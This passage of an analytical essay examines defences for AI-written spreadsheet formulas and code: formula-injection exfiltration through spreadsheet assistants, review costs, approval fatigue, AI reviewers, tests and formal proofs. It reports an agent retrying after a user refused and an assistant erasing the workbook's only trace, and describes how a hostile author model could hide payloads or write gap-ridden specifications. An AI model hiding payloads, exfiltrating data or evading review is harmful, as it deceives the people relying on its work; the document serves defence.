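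Figures for ordinary formula injection don't settle the question either. GCVE's *CWE-1236*, a page in a vulnerability database, listed 440 vulnerabilities of this type in July 2026. Each entry is a software flaw that attackers could have used a thousand times or never. MITRE rates the likelihood of harm as low.

Attackers may not exploit a flaw even if it is serious. In March 2026, Microsoft fixed an Excel flaw that involved a script hidden in a file rather than formula injection. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) describes the flaw as more dangerous when combined with Microsoft's AI assistant. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical but knew of no attacks that used it and thought them unlikely.

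A lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety. A formula can send data without any visible sign, and in some of the Claude tests the assistant erased the only trace in the workbook. An organisation that doesn't log its outgoing network requests might never learn that its data had been sent out.

### Defences

Human approval failed in all three cases. Ramp's assistant didn't require it, Anthropic's didn't show what the user was approving, and OpenAI's setting didn't stop the script. Showing the user the full formula before inserting it is a clear improvement, and this has to happen before the spreadsheet evaluates anything. It still relies on the user being able to recognise a suspicious formula and not clicking "approve" out of habit.

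Blocking network access is a stronger defense because it works even when the model is misled and the user is careless. Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* explains that scripts and spreadsheet functions can contact any address by default. On some paid editions, an administrator can permit only listed addresses. This should have stopped the script in the ChatGPT case if the restriction also covers scripts that an extension runs, but PromptArmor didn't test that. For Excel, PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict linked data types and other content that can contact the network. Such restrictions also disable some legitimate features, such as live share prices, until an administrator approves their sources.

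Google's ordinary permission banner is much less precise than a list of addresses. *Unresolvable error message*, a post on a forum for users of the budgeting service Tiller, quotes the banner as requesting access for every function of this kind in the spreadsheet. The user who posted it could find no obvious way to refuse. A person who clicks "allow" to display a company logo may therefore also allow a formula they have never seen.

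Claude for Excel doesn't support macros, and OpenAI has stopped its model from generating Apps Script. These restrictions remove an attacker's most powerful option, but an assistant that can't write scripts can still leak data, since the attacks on Claude for Excel and Ramp needed only a formula.

Keeping outside data and confidential data in separate workbooks would have helped in those two cases, because the formula sent data from its own workbook. Separation is less reliable if an assistant can run scripts, as the loss of 12 workbooks shows. It also makes it harder to compare outside data with one's own, which is why people import it.

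A list of dangerous functions is hard to keep complete. At launch, Anthropic's list of functions needing approval didn't include those for share prices or translation, which a later version added. It is safer to list the functions that an assistant may use and refuse all others, much as the city dashboards accept only known chart types. Trusted software could check each formula against this list before it enters a cell. Most budgets and forecasts need only arithmetic, look-ups and a few financial functions, so a short list would cover them. The check would also apply to formulas that an attacker got the assistant to write.

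## The work of reviewing what the model wrote

Software can check a spreadsheet formula against a short list of permitted functions. Programs that read bank statements or decide insurance claims are too varied for such a list, so a person usually has to read them. Whether Premise 4 holds then depends on how much work that reading takes and how well people do it.

A reviewer may want to know whether a procedure works, whether it is secure, or whether anything is hidden in it. To find out whether the insurer's program for approving a weight-loss drug works, a reviewer compares its rules with the insurer's policy. To check its security, the reviewer considers inputs the program wasn't meant to receive, such as a chart with text meant to mislead the model that reads it. To find something hidden, the reviewer has to suspect the author and ask what each line is for.

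A favorable answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Kimi K3's code for importing archives, for example, worked well but was insecure. A program that outsiders can't exploit may still approve the wrong patients because its author intended it to. Many studies of code review measure only whether the reviewer approved the code, which doesn't answer any of the three questions.

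### What a review costs

Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs 30 minutes to read a procedure carefully. An organisation has 1,000 requests to process. It can review one stored procedure and run it 1,000 times, or have the model write a new procedure for every request and review each one:

| | One stored procedure | A new procedure each time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer's time | 30 minutes | 500 hours |
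| Total cost | $50 | $50,000 |
| Cost per run | 5 cents | $50 |

If the organisation will pay at most $1 per request for review, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each new procedure. The same budget would buy ten hours of an expert's time to review the stored procedure. Even if the data changed four times and each change required a new half-hour review, review would cost 25 cents per run.

Reuse doesn't by itself make errors rarer. If reviewers miss a serious error in 2% of procedures, an average of 20 in 1,000 runs will be wrong, whether each run uses a new procedure or all of them use the same stored one. The wrong runs are scattered when the procedures are new, whereas a stored procedure has a 98% chance of causing none and a 2% chance of making all 1,000 wrong. Reuse helps because the organisation has only one procedure to review, so it can review it thoroughly enough to bring the 2% down.

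But many questions about data come up only once, and then a single answer costs the full $50. Few people would pay that to learn which birds do the most damage to aircraft.

### More code than people can read

Software companies already face this problem on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It used records of 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project that others can review before they are added. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

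The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its code changes than before. This is fairly good evidence that the code kept working, but weaker evidence about security, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and his colleagues accept that their measures miss many defects. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so most other companies have probably not gone as far.

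Surveys of how teams review code are less reliable than such records. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* that a third of security chiefs still rely on people reviewing code before launch. The news site TechRadar filed the story under Salt Security, which sells security software, so a vendor may well have paid for the survey.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is a university survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% read the changed lines, but only 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on a second developer. Of those surveyed, 69% said line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The researchers didn't try to recruit a representative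 sample.

### What happens to pull requests from agents

Researchers can use public GitHub projects to see what reviewers do as well as what they report. The AIDev dataset contains 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to popular projects, mostly in 2025. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of these pull requests. Of those with a recorded review, 59% had only AI reviews.

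In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' had no review, compared with 35% of the people's, and a person reviewed about 30% in both groups. This comparison is fairer than the earlier figures, which make agents' code look unusually neglected. Some owners may have read a change and merged it without leaving a review. The results mainly show that many popular projects accept code with little recorded checking, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

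Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used the same dataset to examine changes related to security, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. They confirmed 1,293 of these by hand and compared the closed ones with other pull requests:

| Author and type of change | Merged | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, security | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
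| Agent, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| Person, security | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| Person, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Agents' security changes attracted more discussion, with an average of 2.5 comments compared with 1.0, and the researchers conclude that people examine these changes with extra care. But much of the difference in the table seems to come from which agents wrote the changes and how large they were.

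OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of all the pull requests, but few of them were about security, so it accounts for much more of the second row than the first. Project owners typically closed its non-security pull requests within about a minute. For any single agent, security changes took between 1.2 and 3.5 times as long as other changes, compared with 36 times for all agents combined. Owners merged 84–86% of both security and other changes when the descriptions were short or medium-length. The rates differed only for pull requests with long descriptions, at 53.4% for security changes and 60.2% for others.

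A lower acceptance rate also doesn't show that reviewers rejected the right changes. Siddiq and colleagues didn't measure how many of the merged changes contained flaws, or how many of the rejected ones were sound.

### How well people judge the code

In an early study at Stanford, Perry and colleagues compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. According to the summary in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and often rated their insecure solutions as secure. The assistant was much weaker than current ones, so the finding about the code is mainly of historical interest, but programmers who use an assistant may well still be overconfident about the security of their code.

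A newer experiment suggests that overconfidence doesn't depend on AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), programmers completed two security tasks, some with GitHub Copilot and some without, knowing that the researchers would assess their code's security. Nobody in either group produced a fully secure solution, but most were confident that they had. On one task, three people without Copilot and one with it admitted that their code was insecure. On the other task, five people without Copilot and two with it did. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these judgements.

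People also tend not to look for security problems unless something prompts them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant, and only two developers found security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that a program took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could have changed someone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any further concerns. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Fourteen sessions are too few to give a reliable rate, but asking the assistant about further concerns takes little effort.

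Reviewers seem to take longer over code when they believe a model wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, and varied which passages had the label. Reviewers looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length across labelled and unlabelled code, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labelled code no more thoroughly.

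The researchers had put faults into the files but didn't count how many each reviewer found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. The label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Some of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. An organisation that stores procedures should therefore keep the original request with each one.

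### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop examining them closely. Researchers call this *approval fatigue*, and it could affect how people review both code and the permission prompts that agents show before they act.

The best evidence on code comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone.

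Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would still inspect the code as closely as before. However, the number of comments depends on how many problems a reviewer finds as well as how hard they look. If the agents' code improved during 2025, a reviewer who read every line would also have approved more and commented less. The researchers had no measure of code quality and accept that they can't establish the cause.

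Signs of fatigue are clearer with permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

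Developers who review generated code carefully aren't necessarily careful when approving an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

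Better approval prompts might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show only the bare command, though some let the user approve a whole plan instead of every step. But even a firm refusal may not keep the agent within the user's limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one user refused several requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

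A stored procedure avoids most of this. The organisation sets the procedure's permissions once, when somebody has time to think about them, and the executor then blocks anything else without prompting anyone. The danger returns if an application shows its user a new program and a "run" button for every question.

### AI reviewers

If people can't read everything, a model could, though this didn't look promising a year ago. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and spelling.

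Current models are much better. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes to nine large projects, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly every change had introduced a vulnerability that somebody later found and fixed. The few others were repairs that had left a vulnerability in place.

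Each agent received the change, its original description and the rest of the project's code, but no hint about the flaw and no internet access. It got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw, so flagging the right line for the wrong reason didn't count. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the explanations, including its own. A second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on reports that contained any findings.

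| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Average time | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 12.6 minutes | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 3.3 minutes | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 20.8 minutes | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 1.4 minutes | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 5.5 minutes | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 2.7 minutes | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 2.7 minutes | $0.02 |
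| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 11.5 minutes | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four could be chance. The results are impressive because every one of these flaws had got into a widely used project. An AI review costs 44 cents, less than a hundredth of the $50 human review in the earlier example. Using several models helps up to a point. All eight together found 91.3% of the vulnerabilities and missed the other 23.

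In 68% of the cases where an agent missed a vulnerability, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge rejected its explanation. A developer who followed such a report might fix something harmless and leave the real flaw in place.

On average, the agents found about half of the logic errors and nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. Procedures are mostly written in languages such as Python and JavaScript, so their flaws are more likely to be logic errors, such as a missing permission check.

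The benchmark can't show how often the agents raise false alarms. The researchers also gave them versions of the same changes with the vulnerability repaired, and the judge never credited an agent with finding the original flaw. But the judge credits only flaws that are present, so an agent that wrongly reported the repaired flaw would also have received no credit. Three of the top four models reported only 4–13% fewer problems after the repair, and GPT-6 Sol reported 14% fewer. Some of the remaining reports may be right about other flaws, but somebody still has to read them all and may soon become fatigued if most are wrong.

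Tools designed for security review had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mainly because more reviews ended with no findings. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and produced more findings to read.

A model can also review its own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 programs with proven vulnerabilities to the models that had written them, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, so before relying on this result, reviewers would also need to know how often the models call safe programs vulnerable.

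A different model should in principle notice things that the author model overlooks. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that authors and reviewers based on related models or training data may share blind spots, but its data couldn't test this. AI reviewers' suggestions can also make the code harder to read later. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that when developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers, the code grew more in size and complexity than when they adopted suggestions from people.

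### Looking for something hidden

Almost none of this evidence concerns deliberate harm. The vulnerabilities in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues were accidental, and the experiments with human reviewers didn't measure whether anyone could find a hidden payload. A model that finds three-quarters of accidental flaws might find a larger or smaller share of deliberately disguised ones.

Yang and colleagues do cite a smaller benchmark, MalPR-Bench, that pairs malicious pull requests with harmless ones. AI reviewers often blocked a malicious change without identifying what was wrong with it. This would protect the project from that change, but the owner would have little basis for deciding whether to distrust the author's other work. AI control researchers also run experiments in which a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger, untrusted one.

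Self-review does little to catch a hidden payload, because a model that placed one on purpose has no reason to report it. The same applies to the explanation a model supplies with its code. Pawlak and colleagues have the model return one with every program, and note that users who can't read code depend on it. The explanation can reveal an honest misunderstanding, such as counting blank costs as zero, but it can't show that the program does nothing else.

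### Why a short procedure is easier

Most of the research concerns large software projects, where a reviewer has to understand how a change affects thousands of other files. The bird-strike program is a single file of about ten lines, so defenders of the arrangement can reasonably reply that the research overstates how hard their reviews would be.

Some of the same studies support this reply. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty with large changes or changes to several files. The AI reviewers tested by Yang and colleagues found about 70% of vulnerabilities whose cause was in one file, but fewer than 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. Neither study varied length alone, but both results fit common sense.

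A procedure in declarative form is even easier to review. Someone who has never programmed can read "group by species, add up the cost, keep the top five" and see whether it matches the question. To review a program, the organisation needs someone who can read code and knows the data well enough to judge choices such as counting a blank cost as zero.

Pawlak and colleagues concede that users can't review every procedure, so they rely mainly on the sandbox. That is sensible for a one-off question, where the program can only return an answer to its own user and a mistake affects one table. A sandbox is much less adequate for the insurer's program, which can stay inside it and still give thousands of patients the wrong decision. That program is also short, stored and used repeatedly, so it is practical for the insurer to have several people read it.

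## Tests and proofs as a substitute for reading the code

Premise 4 requires someone to establish, with acceptable effort, that the procedure does what the user asked and nothing else. They don't have to read the procedure to do this. Software could do much of the checking, either by running the procedure on many inputs or by verifying a mathematical proof about it. Software isn't subject to approval fatigue, and it applies the same rules whether or not the procedure's author was honest.

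### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. If the test fails, anyone can look at the input and output and see what went wrong. Keles argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that the great strength of testing is that it produces a bug report a person can review. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it covers only the inputs somebody tried.

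Suppose a program calculates patients' ages and gets them wrong for people born on 29 February, who are about one person in 1,461. The chance that *n* randomly chosen test patients include none of them is:

(1 − 1/1,461)ⁿ

With 100 test patients, the faulty program would have a 93% chance of passing. The tester would need about 4,400 patients for a 95% chance of catching the fault. In general, if a fault affects a share *p* of inputs, the tester needs about 3/*p* random tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

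An experienced tester would try 29 February on purpose, because honest mistakes tend to occur in predictable places, but a hidden payload can be triggered by any input. If a program misbehaved for just one ten-digit patient number, a million tests with random numbers would have one chance in 10,000 of finding it, and the tester would have no reason to try that number in particular.

The tester also has to recognise a wrong answer. *Fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, mostly detects crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The insurer's program wouldn't crash if it approved the wrong patient. Functional tests are also a poor guide to security. Kadam reports that leading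 agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects.

Checking every real result, as the bank-statement system does, also covers the rare inputs, but the check comes too late if the procedure has already sent something.

### Why no checker can decide everything

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no software can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever misbehave. *Rice's theorem* covers every property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack.

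No checker can determine for every program whether it ever sends an email. If one could, it would also reveal whether programs finish. For any program Q that sends no emails, we could write a new program that runs Q and then sends one. The new program would send an email only if Q finishes, so checking it would tell us whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is answerable in principle, but they have far too many possible states to search.

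The theorem still allows a cautious checker that rejects any program it can't confirm is harmless, including some that are. It also doesn't apply to restricted languages. For example, the four settings that describe the bird-strike ranking can't express an endless loop, so software can work out everything they will do.

A third option is to have the model that wrote the code supply a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is simple, because each step has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a checker for mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines of Python.

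### Proof-carrying code

George Necula based a method on this difference in 1997. It is for a computer, the *consumer*, that has to run a program from an untrusted *producer*. It works like this:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The producer writes the program and marks facts that hold at certain points, for example that a counter never exceeds the length of a list.
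3. Software goes through the program and derives a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program can't break the policy.
4. The producer finds a proof of the statement and sends it with the program.
5. The consumer derives the statement again from the program it received, and checks the proof against it.
6. If the proof is valid, the consumer runs the program. Otherwise, it rejects it.

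The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the consumer doesn't need to know who the producer is or how it did so. If someone alters the program before it reaches the consumer, the statement to be proved usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy. The consumer has to trust the policy, the software that derives the statement, and the proof checker.

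An author model fits the role of producer well. Here is a small procedure that finds the highest repair cost in a list, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Largest(costs: seq<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires |costs| > 0
  ensures top in costs
  ensures forall c :: c in costs ==> c <= top
{
  top := costs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |costs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |costs|
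    invariant top in costs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> costs[j] <= top
  {
    if costs[i] > top { top := costs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The *specification* is the `requires` line (the list must not be empty) and the two `ensures` lines (the result must be one of the costs, and no cost may be higher than the result). The organisation can write these lines and leave everything between the outer braces to the author model. The `invariant` lines are the marked facts from step 2, which hold each time the program goes round the loop.

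If the verifier accepts this code, the method returns the highest cost for every non-empty list of whole numbers. The verifier would reject a payload that returned a lower cost for one particular list, because that would violate the specification. A million tests would probably miss such a payload.

Dafny differs from Necula's design in that the author supplies hints and an automatic solver looks for the proof, so the organisation has to trust more software. In two other systems, Lean and Rocq, the author supplies the proof and a small core program called the *kernel* checks it.

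The specification of `Largest` doesn't limit the method's running time or define how it should handle a blank cost, so the proof covers neither, and the procedure still needs a sandbox.

### Proofs as a way to control powerful AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use such proofs to control AI systems far more capable than people. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and writes them as ordinary code with proofs, and special hardware runs only code that has a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, and people remain responsible for the specifications, with AI's help. The main attraction is that even a superintelligent system can't prove something false, so whoever runs the code doesn't need to know whether the system that wrote the proof is aligned.

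They also argue that proof is the only safe path. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful and malicious AI may find it.

This argument shows, at most, that a violation exists within a formal model of the system. The real system can fail in ways the model leaves out, such as a fault in a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this and call for formal models of hardware, sensors and tampering, but these are among the hardest parts of their plan.

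Writing the specification is another difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements and postponing ones such as not driving humanity extinct. They think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system could meet that specification and still let the thief in.

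Keles is optimistic about formal verification in general but warns that people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof software. A mistake in any of these can undermine a claim about all possible inputs. Keles also thinks that user-facing software, such as a visual interface, has no single precise standard of correctness to prove it against.

These objections seem strong against a plan that has to contain a superintelligence with no gaps. They are much weaker against a short procedure that ranks costs inside a sandbox, because the procedure's task is easy to define and a gap in the proof would do limited harm.

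### What models can prove now

Most software used to go without proofs because they took too much work to write. For CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Tegmark and Omohundro hoped in 2023 that AI would soon take over writing proofs, and it now does so on a large scale.

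Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, its partner, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was a set of existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds generated inputs into a library. The team turned the outcome that each test expects into a property of the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The work took a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of what Claude proved:

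| The proofs cover | They leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that cause none of these |
| Single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V chip and Linux | Other chips, and programs that do several things at once |

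The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives their length as about 180 million lines, while Keles gives it as a billion. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows its published standard, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

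Proving properties of compiled programs also partly addresses Thompson's concern about corrupted compilers. If such a compiler had added harmful behaviour that broke a property, the proof of that property would fail. As Keles notes, people no longer have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the models of the chip and of Linux.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind did similar work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the machine code of Signal's main library, including that the two sides of a conversation can confirm each other's identity. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs without help.

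Benchmark scores are much worse. In VeriContest, a model must write a specification, a Rust program and a proof from an English description. On one set of 687 problems, with a single attempt at each, GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.9% of the time. These models are older than the current ones, and big projects can use far more computing on each proof. But the benchmark also requires the model to work out a statement of what the program should do, which Claude didn't have to do in the fuzz-test project.

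### Who writes the specification

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so it offers little protection if the specification is wrong. If the user can't read code, the untrusted model that wrote the procedure may well have to write the specification too.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier can accept programs without checking that they give the right result. It reproduces an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and software translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made 1,640 attempts at 164 short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of them (99.1%). But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, which states what must be true of the result, so Dafny had confirmed only that they were well formed and would finish. At least 355 of the accepted programs failed a demanding set of tests. The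 model may have left out the `ensures` line because the example in the prompt had none.

Requiring an `ensures` line doesn't solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a method that should return the largest number in a list but has to satisfy only this:

```dafny
ensures top >= 0
```

A method that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

They also built their own system, which rejects any code whose `ensures` lines don't refer to a separate specification. They ran it ten times on each of the 687 VeriContest problems:

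| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6,870 |
| Dafny accepted every part | 1,545 |
| Also passed hidden tests | 1,316 |
| Also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification | 535 |

Fifteen percent of the fully verified programs failed the tests. A weak specification is a likely cause, though some failures could have come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves. Well over half of the programs that were verified and passed the tests still had a specification that failed VeriContest's checks. The code in these programs was apparently correct, but the proofs established less than they should have.

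A specification can also cover too few inputs. In *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark, a model wrote a `requires` condition that a number *k* must be smaller than the number of different values in a list. The correct condition also allowed the two to be equal. A program can satisfy the faulty specification and still do anything when they are equal.

As far as anyone can tell, these failures were unintentional, but a hostile author model could use the same gaps on purpose. It could write a specification that leaves out the patients it means to harm, then supply a valid proof that its code meets that specification. An organisation worried about this has to get the specification from a source other than the author model, as Tegmark and Omohundro insist.

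It is easier to check that a proof proves the right statement in mathematics. When Anthropic had Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, separate software confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library. No library contains the correct statement of how a particular insurer wants to handle a particular drug, so software can't check that statement the same way.

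### Faults outside the proof

A procedure can also fail in parts that the proof didn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean and proved it correct, but kirancodes.me describes how fuzzing then found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the more encouraging finding that the program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, and that both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered.

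*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system for confirming that programs ran correctly. Engineers had used Lean to verify important parts of the system, but not all of it. Someone who hears that a system is "formally verified" could easily miss that only parts of it were. Keles recommends dropping the phrase and stating which properties of which program have been proved.

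Some languages let an author switch off the proof requirement. Dafny, for example, has annotations that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Whoever runs the code has to reject any that contains them, or the author model could mark its own work as correct.

### What a person still has to read

For Signal, the agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the chip behaves. Lean can check the proof, but people have to trust the specifications and definitions. These are about 250 times shorter than the proof, but still long and difficult to read.

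Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification services, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. The cryptography company Succinct found the same in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Claude could write proofs with little human involvement, because Lean rejects wrong ones, but the underlying definitions were harder to write than the proofs. Reviewers found it much easier to check a formal statement when it sat beside the English version.

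For a short procedure, the benefit depends on how much simpler the specification is than the code. For `Largest`, a reviewer reads three lines instead of the whole loop. For the insurer's program, a full specification of the final decision would be the insurer's rule, and the code for that rule is hardly any longer, so a reviewer may as well read the code. For a program that extracts holdings from a bank's statement, a full specification would have to describe the statement's layout, and could easily be as complicated as the program.

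Someone who can't read a specification can still test it. VeriContest turns the `ensures` lines into a small program and checks whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A user could similarly check that the specification accepts 7 for the list 5, 3, 7 and rejects 0, which would have exposed the weak example above. Like other testing, this can miss a gap that affects only rare inputs.

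### Type checking

A type checker is a much cheaper kind of proof checker, and programmers already use one whenever they compile code in a language such as Scala or Rust. The difference is clearest for a single method:

| Check on `Largest` | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Test on the list 5, 3, 7 | It returns 7 for that list |
| Type check | If it returns anything, the result is a whole number |
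| Proof | It returns the highest cost for every non-empty list |

The type check doesn't distinguish the right cost from a wrong one, but it requires no `ensures` lines, no invariants and no expert in logic.

Types can also express a security rule. TACIT's compiler checks that no function applied to a secret can print it or send it anywhere. The designers wrote that rule once, and it applies to every program any author model writes, so nobody has to write a new specification for each request. The rule against crashes in the Anthropic and Theorem project can be reused in much the same way. Correctness has to be specified separately for each procedure, so specifying it makes most sense for a stored procedure that will run thousands of times.

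Type checkers are large programs with bugs of their own. Anthropic asked Claude to prove Rust's central guarantee, that code without the keyword `unsafe` never accesses invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude instead found dozens of counterexamples. The compiler had accepted one of them, a five-line program that reads freed memory, for more than seven years.

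Claude also found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of the operating system. That verifier does almost the same job as a checker for author models would, and engineers have used and attacked it for years. A new checker is unlikely to have fewer flaws at first, so the sandbox is worth keeping even for procedures that pass.
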